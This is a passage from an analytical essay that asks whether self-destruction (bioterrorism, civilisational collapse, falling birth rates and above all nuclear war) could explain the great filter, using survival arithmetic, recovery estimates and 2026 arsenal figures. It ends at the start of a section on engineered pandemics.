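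Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation, as well as a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true without explaining any of the silence. He defines a stronger version about existential catastrophe, but mainly discusses the weaker one. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

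The urn metaphor suggests that inventions arrive at random. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that each technology builds on others, so people could map which lines of research lead towards dangerous ones. This would help only if the map showed the danger before somebody built the technology, and in 1933 nuclear physicists had little indication of how hard a bomb would be to make.

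Schneier reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks attackers have an advantage over defenders. He argues that a small group will eventually be able to destroy the species, and that "if they can, sooner or later they will". He blames the "six-sigma guy", someone six standard deviations from the average. On a bell curve, about one person in a billion is that far out in a given direction, which would be around eight people alive today.

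"Sooner or later" is true if the yearly danger stays above some fixed level, but not if it shrinks fast enough. Suppose civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of ending this year and the risk then falls by a twentieth every year. The risks for all future years add up to only about 20 per cent, and the chance of never being destroyed in this way is about 82 per cent. A reader named Jon replied to Schneier that a great many people are working to prevent disaster, and compared them to the programmers who fixed the Y2K bug and got little credit. Such work could prove Schneier wrong without eliminating the danger, as long as it keeps reducing it fast enough.

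### How far to trust the arithmetic

Capable actors are not fully independent, because they read the same news, live through the same wars and learn from one another. If this makes them dangerous at the same times, without changing how dangerous each is on average, civilisation lasts longer, because several triggers in the same year do no more damage than one that ends it. For 180,000 actors with an average trigger rate of one in ten million a year, the median survival time rises from 39 to about 83 years if all the danger falls in crisis years, which come once a century on average. If all 180,000 always made the same choice, they would amount to a single actor, and the median would be about seven million years.

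So for given trigger rates, it is pessimistic to assume that people act independently. But people can also influence each other in ways that raise the rates. Bostrom expects that if one person destroyed a city with an easily made bomb, people everywhere would become aware of the option, and some would copy the attack.

The figure of 180,000 is also a weak estimate of E. Sotos's definition of E requires the ability to design a germ, produce it and deliver it on a scale that ends civilisation, and publishing five papers on genetic techniques does not mean that someone can do all of this. He acknowledges that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms and that some authors publish under more than one name. The 180,000 are better understood as people who might become capable after some future discovery. *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* (2017) examines why bioethicists warn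 of catastrophic bioterrorism when new biotechnologies emerge, a habit almost as old as their field. This long record of warnings is a reason not to assume that the next discovery will make all 180,000 people capable.

Suppose that only one author in a hundred ever became capable, which would make E 1,800. If these were chosen at random from the pool in the minority example, there would be an 83 per cent chance that they included none of the 18 reckless authors. Civilisation would then look extremely safe, with a median survival time of about 390,000 years. If they included one of the 18, the median would be about 700 years. Because people retire and others take their place, a reckless author would eventually become capable, and the median over many generations would be about 3,900 years. A smaller E therefore gives civilisation more time, but one safe generation doesn't show that the next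 will be safe. The count also leaves out people outside the pool, such as technicians, scientists in secret laboratories and anyone who learns the skills in order to misuse them.

Sotos also assumes that an attempt never fails. If only one in a hundred succeeded, the median survival time in the minority example would rise from 38 years to about 3,800, with a failed attempt roughly every 55 years. Those failures would warn defenders, though attackers could also learn from them what to change. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) gives some reason to expect attempts with germs to fail. It notes that epidemics tend to limit themselves, because transmission becomes harder as the population thins out, but allows that an engineered germ could push a civilisation to extinction.

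How often attempts fail depends on what counts as success. Sotos counts a civilisation as ended once it can no longer communicate across interstellar distances, and he argues that a moderately lethal attack could cause this by disrupting the industries on which a crowded planet depends. An attack can meet this standard more easily, but the civilisation is also more likely to recover. One that regained its radio telescopes after two centuries would count as ended in Sotos's model, even though it could still expand.

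He gives a more careful answer to the objection that defences will improve. Attackers can switch methods whenever a defence appears, so if there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, the danger would last for a million years. The influenza virus has about 14,000 units in its genetic code, and there are about 880 million ways to change two of them. People would also have to manufacture each remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, and distribute it before the germ took hold. Leaders would have to make the right decisions quickly, while the attacker might be trying to disrupt those decisions.

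The most convincing part of this reply is that a defence is hard to deliver in time. The point about a million attacks is less convincing, since Sotos admits that only a small fraction of the influenza variants would behave differently, and isolating infected people works against many germs at once. But if E and P were both high, there might be no time for defences to improve. With 1,000 capable actors (E) and a trigger rate of one in a thousand per actor per year (P), the median survival time would be about eight months.

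Finally, society might catch reckless actors before they do anything. Ćirković warns against treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people, because its membership changes and repression may add to it. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. A novel is not evidence of how often repression has this effect, but policing can achieve only so much when new people replace those who are caught, even if repression produces few of them.

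The number of reckless actors at large equals the number who appear each year multiplied by the years each remains free. The 18 in the example could come from one new reckless actor appearing each year and staying free for 18 years. If the police caught each one after nine years, there would be nine at any time, and the median survival time would double to about 75 years. But if police methods also raised the number of new reckless actors to two a year, there would be 18 again, and the median would return to 38 years.

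## What a disaster must do to count as the great filter

A civilisation with a median survival time of 38 years is in serious trouble, but its trouble does not explain an empty sky. Other civilisations may be more careful, and this one may rebuild. To account for much of the great filter, a disaster has to meet four conditions:

1. It strikes nearly every civilisation that reaches humanity's stage.
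2. It strikes before they have spread beyond its reach.
3. They do not recover, or they fail again each time they do.
4. Nothing else that could expand, such as their machines or a later species, takes their place.

Hanson's essay includes all four requirements in some form but never lists them together. A disaster that fails to meet one of them would not count as the great filter, but it could still kill everyone on Earth.

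### From risk to filter size

If a share *s* of civilisations gets past a danger, that danger has a filter size of −log₁₀(*s*). A danger that ends half of them therefore has a size of only 0.3.

In *The Precipice* (2020), which *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites for its comparison of extinction risks, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. Those are the odds of Russian roulette. But five civilisations in six would survive such a century, so the filter size is log₁₀(6/5), or about 0.08. If every civilisation faced the same risk in every century, the sizes would add up, and it would take 76 centuries, or about 7,600 years, to leave one civilisation in a million. (Ord's estimate is for this century only, so the 7,600 years are not his forecast.)

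A danger can therefore be grave for us yet explain almost none of the silence, so the silence is poor evidence about such dangers. An empty sky can rule out values of *b* that are too high by many powers of ten, but it would look practically the same whether five in six civilisations survive a century or all of them do. Checking Ord's estimate requires studying the risks directly.

### Why the exceptions matter most

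Sotos's figure of one survivor in 10²⁴ after 80 median survival times depends on every civilisation facing the same danger. If each civilisation has the same yearly hazard *h* (E × P in his formula), the share that survives for *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and the median survival time is 0.693/*h* years.

Now suppose that the hazard varies from one civilisation to another. A simple choice is an exponential distribution with mean *m*, in which most civilisations are somewhat safer than average and a few are much more dangerous. To find the share that survives, we average e^(−*ht*) over all the hazards:

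∫₀^∞ (1/*m*) e^(−*h*/*m*) e^(−*ht*) d*h* = 1 / (1 + *mt*)

A civilisation with the average hazard has a median survival time of 0.693/*m*. After 80 of these periods, *mt* is 80 × 0.693, or about 55.5, and the share of civilisations still alive is 1/56.5, or about 1.8 per cent. Sotos did not make this calculation, which reduces the size of his filter from 24 to 1.75 with the same average hazard over the same time.

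The table repeats the comparison with the average hazard set to one in six per century.

| Civilisations left | If all face the same hazard | If hazards vary exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,500 years | 54,000 years |
| 1 in a million | 7,600 years | 550 million years |
| 1 in 100 billion | 14,000 years | 55 trillion years |

The difference arises because the dangerous civilisations die early, so the average hazard among the survivors keeps falling. Sotos writes that letting trigger rates vary around a mean would make survival less likely. This is true of the actors inside one civilisation, because any of them can end it for everybody, though the effect is usually slight. Variation between civilisations has the opposite effect, because a reckless civilisation destroys only itself.

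The exponential distribution is an arbitrary choice, and it favours survival because it lets some civilisations have a hazard arbitrarily close to zero. If no civilisation could get its hazard below a tenth of the average, the share alive after the same 80 median survival times would be about one in 13,000 instead of one in 56. The minimum would matter more over longer periods. Evidence that a danger threatens the typical civilisation is therefore not enough to show that it is the great filter, because even the most careful civilisations must be unable to escape it.

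This quantifies the "very high reliability" that Hanson required. If one civilisation in a hundred is permanently safe from a danger, the danger's filter size can never exceed two, however quickly it kills the other ninety-nine.

Several dangers together do not necessarily make a larger filter than one alone. If nuclear war, engineered germs and misused machines each end 99 civilisations in 100, each is a filter of size two. The three sizes add up to six if the survivors of each danger are a random selection, but the total is still two if the same one in 100 survives all three. Filter sizes can be added only when each is measured among the civilisations that have already passed the previous filters. A civilisation able to control one dangerous technology is probably better than average at controlling the next.

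### The deadline

A danger also has to end a civilisation before that civilisation spreads beyond the reach of a single disaster. If spreading that far takes 200 years, a risk of one in six per century gives a filter of size 0.16. A filter of size six would require an annual risk of about 7 per cent over the same 200 years. If dispersal takes 10,000 years, an annual risk of 0.14 per cent is enough. Nobody knows how long dispersal takes, and this uncertainty matters as much as uncertainty about the danger itself.

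The deadline differs between dangers. Hanson thought that an ecological disaster would have to come before a civilisation could transcend its biology, for instance by moving to machine intelligence, since machines do not need forests or harvests. Sotos argues for treating a civilisation spread over several planets as several civilisations, each with its own E and P, since treating them as one assumes that a single attack kills them all. He adds that the trigger rate might change on planets that had watched a sister planet destroy itself. They might become more careful, although the section of society that Bostrom worries about might also follow the example.

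### Recovery from collapse

Drake's equation includes a term for how long a civilisation lasts and, as Hanson observed, assumes that it never comes back. Sotos's formula does the same. This may be the weakest point in many accounts of self-destruction, because wrecking an industrial society is much easier than preventing anyone from ever building another.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it. A thousand-year dark age may be fully recoverable. According to the EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse*, Ord classifies unrecoverable collapse as one of the three main types of existential catastrophe. A collapse could count towards the filter only if it is unrecoverable.

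The most detailed estimate is a draft that the researcher Luisa Rodriguez wrote in 2019 and 2020. She took a pessimistic case in which the survivors lose both industry and farming and start again as hunter-gatherers. Our species needed 200,000 to 300,000 years to get from there to a technological society. Rodriguez judged that the survivors' descendants would do it 3 to 90 times faster, because they would inherit books, engines, scrap metal and seed stores, even though easily reached natural resources would be scarcer. Her best guess for the recovery time was 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000. Assuming a natural extinction rate of one in 870,000 a year, she put the odds that people would recover before a natural disaster wiped them out at between 97 and 99.99 per cent.

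These odds count only natural extinction as a failure and leave out the possibility that people survive indefinitely without rebuilding industry. Farming would probably arise again, since it arose independently in several regions after the last ice age. The philosopher Karim Jebari doubted in a talk that industry would return, because the industrial revolution happened only once. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* replies that industrialisation spread around the world too quickly for anyone else to invent it separately. Mills and colleagues raised the same difficulty about steps in evolution.

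Historians disagree about whether Rome or Song dynasty China came close to industrialising. Rodriguez guessed that the right conditions for industrialising arise on average 10,000 years after farming begins. On the more pessimistic assumption that the industrial revolution had only a 10 per cent chance of happening as early as it did, the average wait would be 90,000 years. Humanity would probably survive natural disasters for much longer than even that.

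When she published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong and said she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely. Her main reason was extreme climate change, which could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming harder than it was for the first farmers. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* also gives reasons to expect that people would survive a collapse, but adds that there has been very little research on the subject. I put little weight on the difference between 97 and 99.99 per cent, but it is hard to find an argument that brings the odds down to one in a thousand, let alone one in a million.

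A civilisation that recovers from collapse gets another attempt at expansion, though it may run into the same danger again. The size of the filter then depends on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. With Rodriguez's figures, humanity might fit about 26 attempts into the 870,000 years it can expect before a natural extinction if each recovery took 33,000 years, and a few thousand if each took a century or two. If each attempt had a one in a million chance of leading to visible expansion, the extra attempts would shrink the filter from size six to between about two and a half and four and a half. For collapse to produce a filter of a given size, each attempt must therefore have a much lower chance of success than it would need if collapse were final.

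In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson extended the argument to extinction. He estimated that Earth will support life for another 1.5 billion years and that hard evolutionary steps are spaced about that far apart, so probably none occurred in the past half billion years. On this view, a disaster could kill every human and most other animals and still leave complex cells and sexual reproduction intact. Evolution would then have plenty of time to produce something like us again. Hanson concluded that nearly all the disasters people worry about would cause "only a delay, not a filter".

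I think this goes too far. Gaps between hard steps vary so much that human intelligence may well have been a hard step after all. If the gaps average 1.5 billion years and follow the roughly exponential pattern in his own model, more than a quarter of them are shorter than half a billion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list intelligence as a candidate, and if they are right, Earth would probably not produce a second intelligent species in the time it has left. A second species would also face the dangers that killed the first. If each replacement took 100 million years to evolve, there would be time for about 15 attempts, which would raise the chance that one succeeds by little more than a factor of ten. The argument is still right that a claim about extinction depends on how hard intelligence is to evolve, which people who discuss nuclear war or pandemics as filters seldom mention.

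### Filters without extinction

Hanson's *Two Types of Future Filters* mainly compares two groups of failures. Wars and similar disasters count as "too little coordination" because a world government might have prevented them. In "too much coordination", a world government prevents anyone from leaving, perhaps because its rulers fear that colonists would escape their control and eventually grow more powerful than the government at home. Hanson was about equally worried about both, and said he did not know whether more or less world government would make a filter less likely.

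Unlike a war that kills everyone, which has to happen only once, a ban on expansion has to work for a very long time. For a ban to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, its chance of breaking down in any one year must be below one in 1.4 billion. Hanson found it hard to imagine a ban lasting as long as civilisation did, and nearly every civilisation would need one for bans to explain the silence. A much shorter ban could still lead to extinction by keeping everybody on one planet while other risks accumulated. If the risk of extinction were one in six per century, about one civilisation in a million would survive a ban of 7,600 years. Variation between civilisations weakens this combined explanation too, because a government strong enough to enforce the ban might also be good at preventing disasters.

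The novelist Charles Stross has observed that a future filter could prevent life from colonising other planets without otherwise harming it. *Beware general visible prey* (Hanson, 2015) quotes his comparison with the Kessler syndrome, in which satellites and debris in low orbit collide and produce more debris until the region becomes too dangerous to cross. The Kessler syndrome illustrates the idea clearly, but it would fail the test of permanence. Thin air at the edge of the atmosphere gradually drags low debris down, and even a ten-thousand-year wait for a clear path would be a negligible delay on a galactic timescale.

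Lasting stagnation is a better candidate, and a simulation shows how it could arise without a government enforcing it. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) took ten imagined futures for our civilisation and ran each one 200 times over 1,000 years. Technology grows at a steady rate while resources run down. When they run out, or a random disaster strikes, the civilisation loses part of its technology, lies dormant for some decades, and then restarts with a fraction of its original resources. In seven of the ten futures, it collapsed in every run. It was active for between 38 and 100 per cent of the time, and in most futures this depended mainly on how fast it used up resources and how much it got back after a collapse.

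Blanco and colleagues suggest that the Galaxy may seem silent because its civilisations are active only intermittently. That could help explain why we have received no message, but a civilisation that is active 38 per cent of the time is only about 2.6 times harder to detect, which is a filter of size 0.4. They acknowledge that their values are assumptions. Their model also assumes that recovery always follows collapse, so its results are not evidence of how often real civilisations would recover.

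In "Living with the Land", one of the ten futures, resources last for 240 years. The first collapse destroys four fifths of the technology, and each restart brings back only a tenth of the resources, enough for 24 years. With these values, technology never regains its original level after the first collapse and eventually settles below a fifth of it. People survive, and the model counts them as active whenever they have any resources, but they will not build starships. If the first industrial society on a planet always used up what a second one would need, every civilisation would get only one attempt at expansion. This would be a filter that required neither extinction nor anyone's agreement. Nobody has shown that the first society would always do this. Rodriguez expected scarce resources to slow recovery, not to stop it, and ruined cities contain a lot of refined metal that a later society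 could reuse.

The other way a civilisation can stagnate is by choice. Blanco and colleagues cite a proposal that growing civilisations either burn out or go through a "homeostatic awakening", in which they curb their expansion for the sake of long-term balance. Von Hoerner suspected something similar in 1973. It requires the same agreement among everybody for as long as the civilisation lasts.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, argues that the great filter may be a falling birth rate, which would require neither violence nor agreement. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The world average fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and Dougan believes it has since dropped below replacement. If it declines to 1.35, as he extrapolates, the population would peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and fall below 10,000 shortly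 after the year 3000. At 0.6, which he gives as South Korea's present rate, the population would fall to 10,000 in 2434.

Dougan thinks that other intelligent species would follow the same path because they would also meet four conditions. They would be at the top of their food chain, with no need for many young; they would learn to keep their infants alive; they would learn to control reproduction; and they would become comfortable enough that having children competed with other ways of spending a life. He calls the last condition the most controversial, and rightly, since it extends a human social pattern of the past few generations to every intelligent species in the universe.

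Dougan's forecast treats humanity as one population with one birth rate. Suppose that at the peak one person in a thousand belongs to groups that grow by 1 per cent a year and keep their children as members, while everyone else declines as fast as Dougan predicts, tenfold every 150 years. The total population would fall to about 300 million around 2375 and then rise again. Such groups might not last, because birth rates have been falling in most societies and children leave the communities they grew up in. But a few lasting groups would be enough for a recovery, for the same reason that a few willing settlers are enough to start an expansion. Dougan considers another kind of rebound, in which a shrinking population makes life worse and having children relatively more attractive, but dismisses it for lack of evidence, although his own forecast extends about sixty years of data across ten centuries.

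Depopulation at the slower rate also leaves nearly a thousand years to settle other worlds, and for much of that time there would be more people than lived on Earth before farming began. Dougan answers that a small, ageing population might lack the workers and inventors to attempt it. He recognises that machines could do that work, but replies that they will probably never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the Galaxy, and that they will stop when the last human dies. This argument is circular, because it infers how machines behave from the empty sky and then uses that behaviour to explain the empty sky. Machines could also copy themselves and spread without being conscious.

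## Nuclear weapons as a candidate filter

Splitting or fusing atomic nuclei releases more than a million times as much energy as burning the same weight of petrol. A reactor releases it slowly enough to power a city, while a bomb releases it in about a millionth of a second. In Project Orion, an American research programme that ran from 1958 to 1965, the physicists Ted Taylor and Freeman Dyson planned a ship that would propel itself by dropping small nuclear bombs behind it one at a time. Each explosion would push against a heavy plate at the rear, and giant shock absorbers would protect the crew. In 1959 the team used chemical explosives to fly a model one metre wide to a height of more than 50 metres.

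In 1968 Dyson worked out a version for travel between stars. It would weigh 400,000 tonnes and set off a one-megaton bomb every three seconds for ten days, 300,000 bombs in all. That would bring it to about 3 per cent of the speed of light, fast enough to reach the nearest star in about 130 years. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) counted 12,187 nuclear warheads worldwide in January 2026, so one ship would need about 25 times as many bombs as now exist.

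A 1963 arms control treaty also outlawed Orion's engine, which was driven by nuclear explosions. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which protected people from fallout.

### Two leaders

Sotos notes that designs for nuclear weapons are comparatively well known, but he counts only the American and Russian leaders as capable actors. Besides a design, a capable actor needs plants to make plutonium or enriched uranium, and enough warheads and missiles to bring down civilisation. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but the United States and Russia hold 83 per cent of the warheads available for use.

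If each of the two leaders has a trigger rate of one in a thousand a year, the survival formula gives a median survival time of about 350 years and an 18 per cent chance that civilisation ends within a century. Counting China's leader as a third capable actor would cut the median to about 230 years.

The formula treats the leaders as independent, but they aren't, since one launch would provoke the other. Retaliation doesn't change the result, because the formula already counts the first launch as the end. But each side's fear of the other can change it by affecting the chance of a first launch. If the two leaders were dangerous only at the same moments, and each still had an average rate of one in a thousand per year, they would count as a single actor and the median would double to about 690 years.

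But fear can also raise the rates. A leader who believes that enemy missiles are on the way has a few minutes to decide whether to launch or risk losing weapons on the ground. Suppose the trigger rate is one in a thousand in calm years but ten times higher in crisis years, which make up one year in twenty. The median falls to about 240 years, and a third of the danger comes from the crisis years. A rival's ability to strike back makes a planned attack less attractive but a mistaken one more likely, so each leader's trigger rate would change if the other disarmed.

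### Two near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, which the Americans did not know, and its crew was out of contact with Moscow and could not tell whether war had begun. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, recalled decades later that the captain had ordered the torpedo made ready and that another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him. Historians still disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

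A single torpedo could have led President Kennedy to order an attack that might have ended civilisation. Far more people can start a nuclear war than can fight one to the end, so the trigger rates of the two leaders have to include attacks that their subordinates might provoke.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had registered as rocket exhaust. Petrov had no power to launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted a report of five missiles.

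These cases show that accident or misjudgement could trigger a nuclear war. They aren't enough to calculate a yearly probability, because nobody knows how likely either incident was to end in war. The table shows how much the yearly probability depends on that likelihood, assuming two such incidents in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

| Chance that such an incident leads to nuclear war | Yearly risk of war | Median time until a war |
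|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.3% | 53 years |
| 1 in 10 | 0.26% | 270 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.026% | 2,700 years |

The true number of incidents is also higher than two, since there were other false alarms, some of which governments keep secret. Petrov's judgement may have been luck, or it may show the system working as intended, since armies put people between satellites and missiles to make such judgements.

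We can infer little more from the absence of nuclear war. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of 77 years without one would be 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent a year it would be 93 per cent. Only annual risks of about 4 per cent or higher look implausible. Observer selection distorts this record less than the history of life, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them.

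Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating the threat of large-scale war from the spread of constitutional democracy, with extra weight on the states that hold large arsenals. They rely on the theory that democracies rarely fight one another. This theory might help estimate the risk of planned wars, but it is of little use for estimating the risk of a war started by a false alarm, such as clouds mistaken for missiles. India and Pakistan, both with elected governments, also fought over Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

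### From fires to famine

The explosions would kill tens or hundreds of millions of people. The danger to everyone else comes mainly from smoke. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies report that Congress requested, reviews each step from bomb to famine.

The flash from a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by wrecking buildings. If there is enough to burn and the weather is right, the fires merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years. It absorbs sunlight there, so the ground gets darker and colder, rainfall patterns shift and crops fail. Damage to the ozone layer would also let more ultraviolet light through.

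For *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022), Xia, Robock and colleagues put six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, into a climate model. They used the resulting temperature, rain and sunlight in models of four major crops and of ocean fish. They then calculated how many people each country could feed two years after the war if countries stopped trading food and each person fed got just enough to live on. The table gives four of the six cases.

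| War | Soot, in million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 weapons of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

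After the smallest of these wars, the world's crops would provide about 7 per cent fewer calories over five years. After the largest, the loss would reach about 90 per cent. Famine would kill many times more people than the bombs, most of them in countries that had not been attacked.

The larger wars in the table involve more weapons than the combatants are likely to use. India and Pakistan together have about 360 warheads, fewer than the 500 assumed in the table. The United States and Russia have about 3,570 deployed, although both have thousands more in storage. The National Academies committee chose 2,000 warheads for its largest scenario and 150 for a regional war. It judged that a country would be more likely to fire about half its arsenal than all of it.

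The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how many people any of its scenarios would kill. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how farming and society would respond. It left out radioactive fallout, which was not part of its task.

### The dispute over soot

Most researchers agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a split by employer that goes back to the 1980s. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it.

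Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fire from a single bomb in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018). Nearly all the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash out. Critics replied that the team had based the target on a suburb of Atlanta, which holds much less fuel than a dense South Asian city. Two years later, Wagman and colleagues at the Livermore laboratory found that smoke from lightly built areas, which have less fuel, stayed low, but that a hundred firestorms in heavily built areas could block sunlight for about four years.

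Even the weapons laboratories have produced a result in which a regional nuclear war cools the planet. The dispute is largely about what modern cities contain and how it burns. The National Academies committee found that there are no good maps of fuel in cities, that old urban fires may be a poor guide to new ones, and that nobody knows how well rubble burns or how much soot rain would remove.

Ross thinks institutional interests have shaped these judgements. If cooling were severe, even a successful first strike would starve the attacker, which would undermine a strategy that the laboratories' weapons serve. He also complains that laboratory scientists don't work with their civilian colleagues. These concerns are a reason to want joint studies, but they aren't evidence of how high the smoke would rise. Many of the civilian scientists also had a motive, since they hoped their work would discourage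 nuclear war. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

If the severe predictions are right, nuclear war is deadlier, but leaders who believe them also have less reason to start one.

### Mass death and extinction

Roughly a billion people survive even the worst case in the table. For humanity to fall to 10,000, a number at which extinction becomes a serious possibility, all but one in 100,000 of those survivors would have to die. Many would live in the Southern Hemisphere, far from most targets, and the models suggest that Australia and New Zealand would keep much more of their harvest than northern countries. The soot would settle over a decade or so, after which farming could recover.

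Fallout, disease, ultraviolet light and the collapse of trade would add to the deaths, and no model includes all of them. But to cause extinction, these effects would have to reach every island and remote valley. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in 1,000, compared with one in six for all dangers combined.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports other estimates, from a tournament in which experts and people with strong forecasting records debated one another's predictions. Participants estimated the chance by 2100 of a nuclear catastrophe (one that kills more than a tenth of humanity) and of extinction through nuclear war.

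| Group | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction through nuclear war by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% |

The two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction differ by a factor of seven, and no past case exists to check them against. Yet both groups thought that the great majority of nuclear catastrophes would leave survivors. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate, which suggests that about one catastrophe in 50 would lead to extinction according to the forecasters, and one in 15 according to the experts.

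### Arsenals and talks in 2026

The total number of warheads fell from 12,241 to 12,187 in 2025 because countries dismantled retired weapons, but the number available for use rose by 131.

| State | Deployed, January 2026 | Available for use, January 2025 | Available for use, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,309 | 4,400 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| China | 34 | 600 | 620 |
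| France | 280 | 290 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 4,012 | 9,614 | 9,745 |

All the figures are SIPRI estimates. Global Issues' *Amid Rising Military Tension in War Zones, World’s Nuclear Powers are Modernizing* (2026) reports that between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. These warheads matter most for accidents like the one in 1983 because they leave a leader the least time to check a warning.

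New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) notes that this left the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century. President Putin had offered to keep the limits for a time, but the US government showed no interest because it did not want to restrict its own forces while China's were growing.

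Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Садитесь, тройка!* that the US and Russian governments did not have even an informal understanding. If the deal existed, it expired in August. Some Cold War agreements that reduce the risk of misunderstandings remain in force, but they do not limit weapons.

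On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing the risks. In a hint of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. But previous talks have been fragile. China declined to follow up a November 2023 meeting with the United States because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, and the United States broke off its strategic dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

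The most practical proposals would lower the trigger rate without changing the arsenals. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) recommends that the United States, Russia and China warn one another before missile tests and space launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, and China voluntarily gave notice of missile tests in 2024 and 2026. China could also set up a crisis centre staffed around the clock, like those in the United States and Russia. On 11 September 2001, the American centre used its line to assure the Kremlin that the American alert was not aimed at Russia.

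Smaller arsenals would limit the damage if prevention failed. On the morning of the summit, Trump said of nuclear weapons that "you only need about ten", though he added that deep American cuts would be hard for him. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had ten warheads, the total would be 90, fewer than were used in the smallest war that Xia and colleagues modelled. There would then probably be no capable actors.

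### How much of a filter?

Hanson named nuclear war as a scenario to take especially seriously if part of the filter lies ahead. Of the four conditions for a great filter, nuclear war best meets the one about timing, because nuclear arsenals came long before any settlement that could survive without Earth.

Nuclear war does much worse on permanence. Extinction is unlikely by most estimates, and Rodriguez's work suggests survivors would probably rebuild. Suppose every civilisation has a nuclear war before it spreads and one such war in ten ends it for good, which is more pessimistic than the tournament experts' estimates. Nine in ten still get through, so the filter size is 0.05. Reducing a million civilisations to one would take about 131 such wars per civilisation before it spread.

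The small number of actors capable of waging nuclear war is another reason to doubt that it stops nearly every civilisation. If 180,000 people could end civilisation, at least a few of them would likely be reckless on almost any planet. With only two such actors, much depends on who they are, how well they understand each other and whether their satellites trigger false alarms by mistaking sunlight for missiles. Some worlds would escape nuclear war because they had careful leaders or a single government with no nuclear rival.

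The estimates for Earth also depend on the arsenals it happens to have. The world's stock peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, but it could physically have grown larger. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard warned that hydrogen bombs built to spread radioactive cobalt might kill everyone. No state is known to have built such an arsenal, but a civilisation that did would be much less likely to recover from a war. A civilisation preparing a fleet of Dyson's starships would have stockpiled millions of one-megaton bombs before the first ship left. For nuclear war to explain much of the silence, nearly every civilisation would have to build arsenals this dangerous and then use them on itself.

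## Engineered pandemics as a candidate filter

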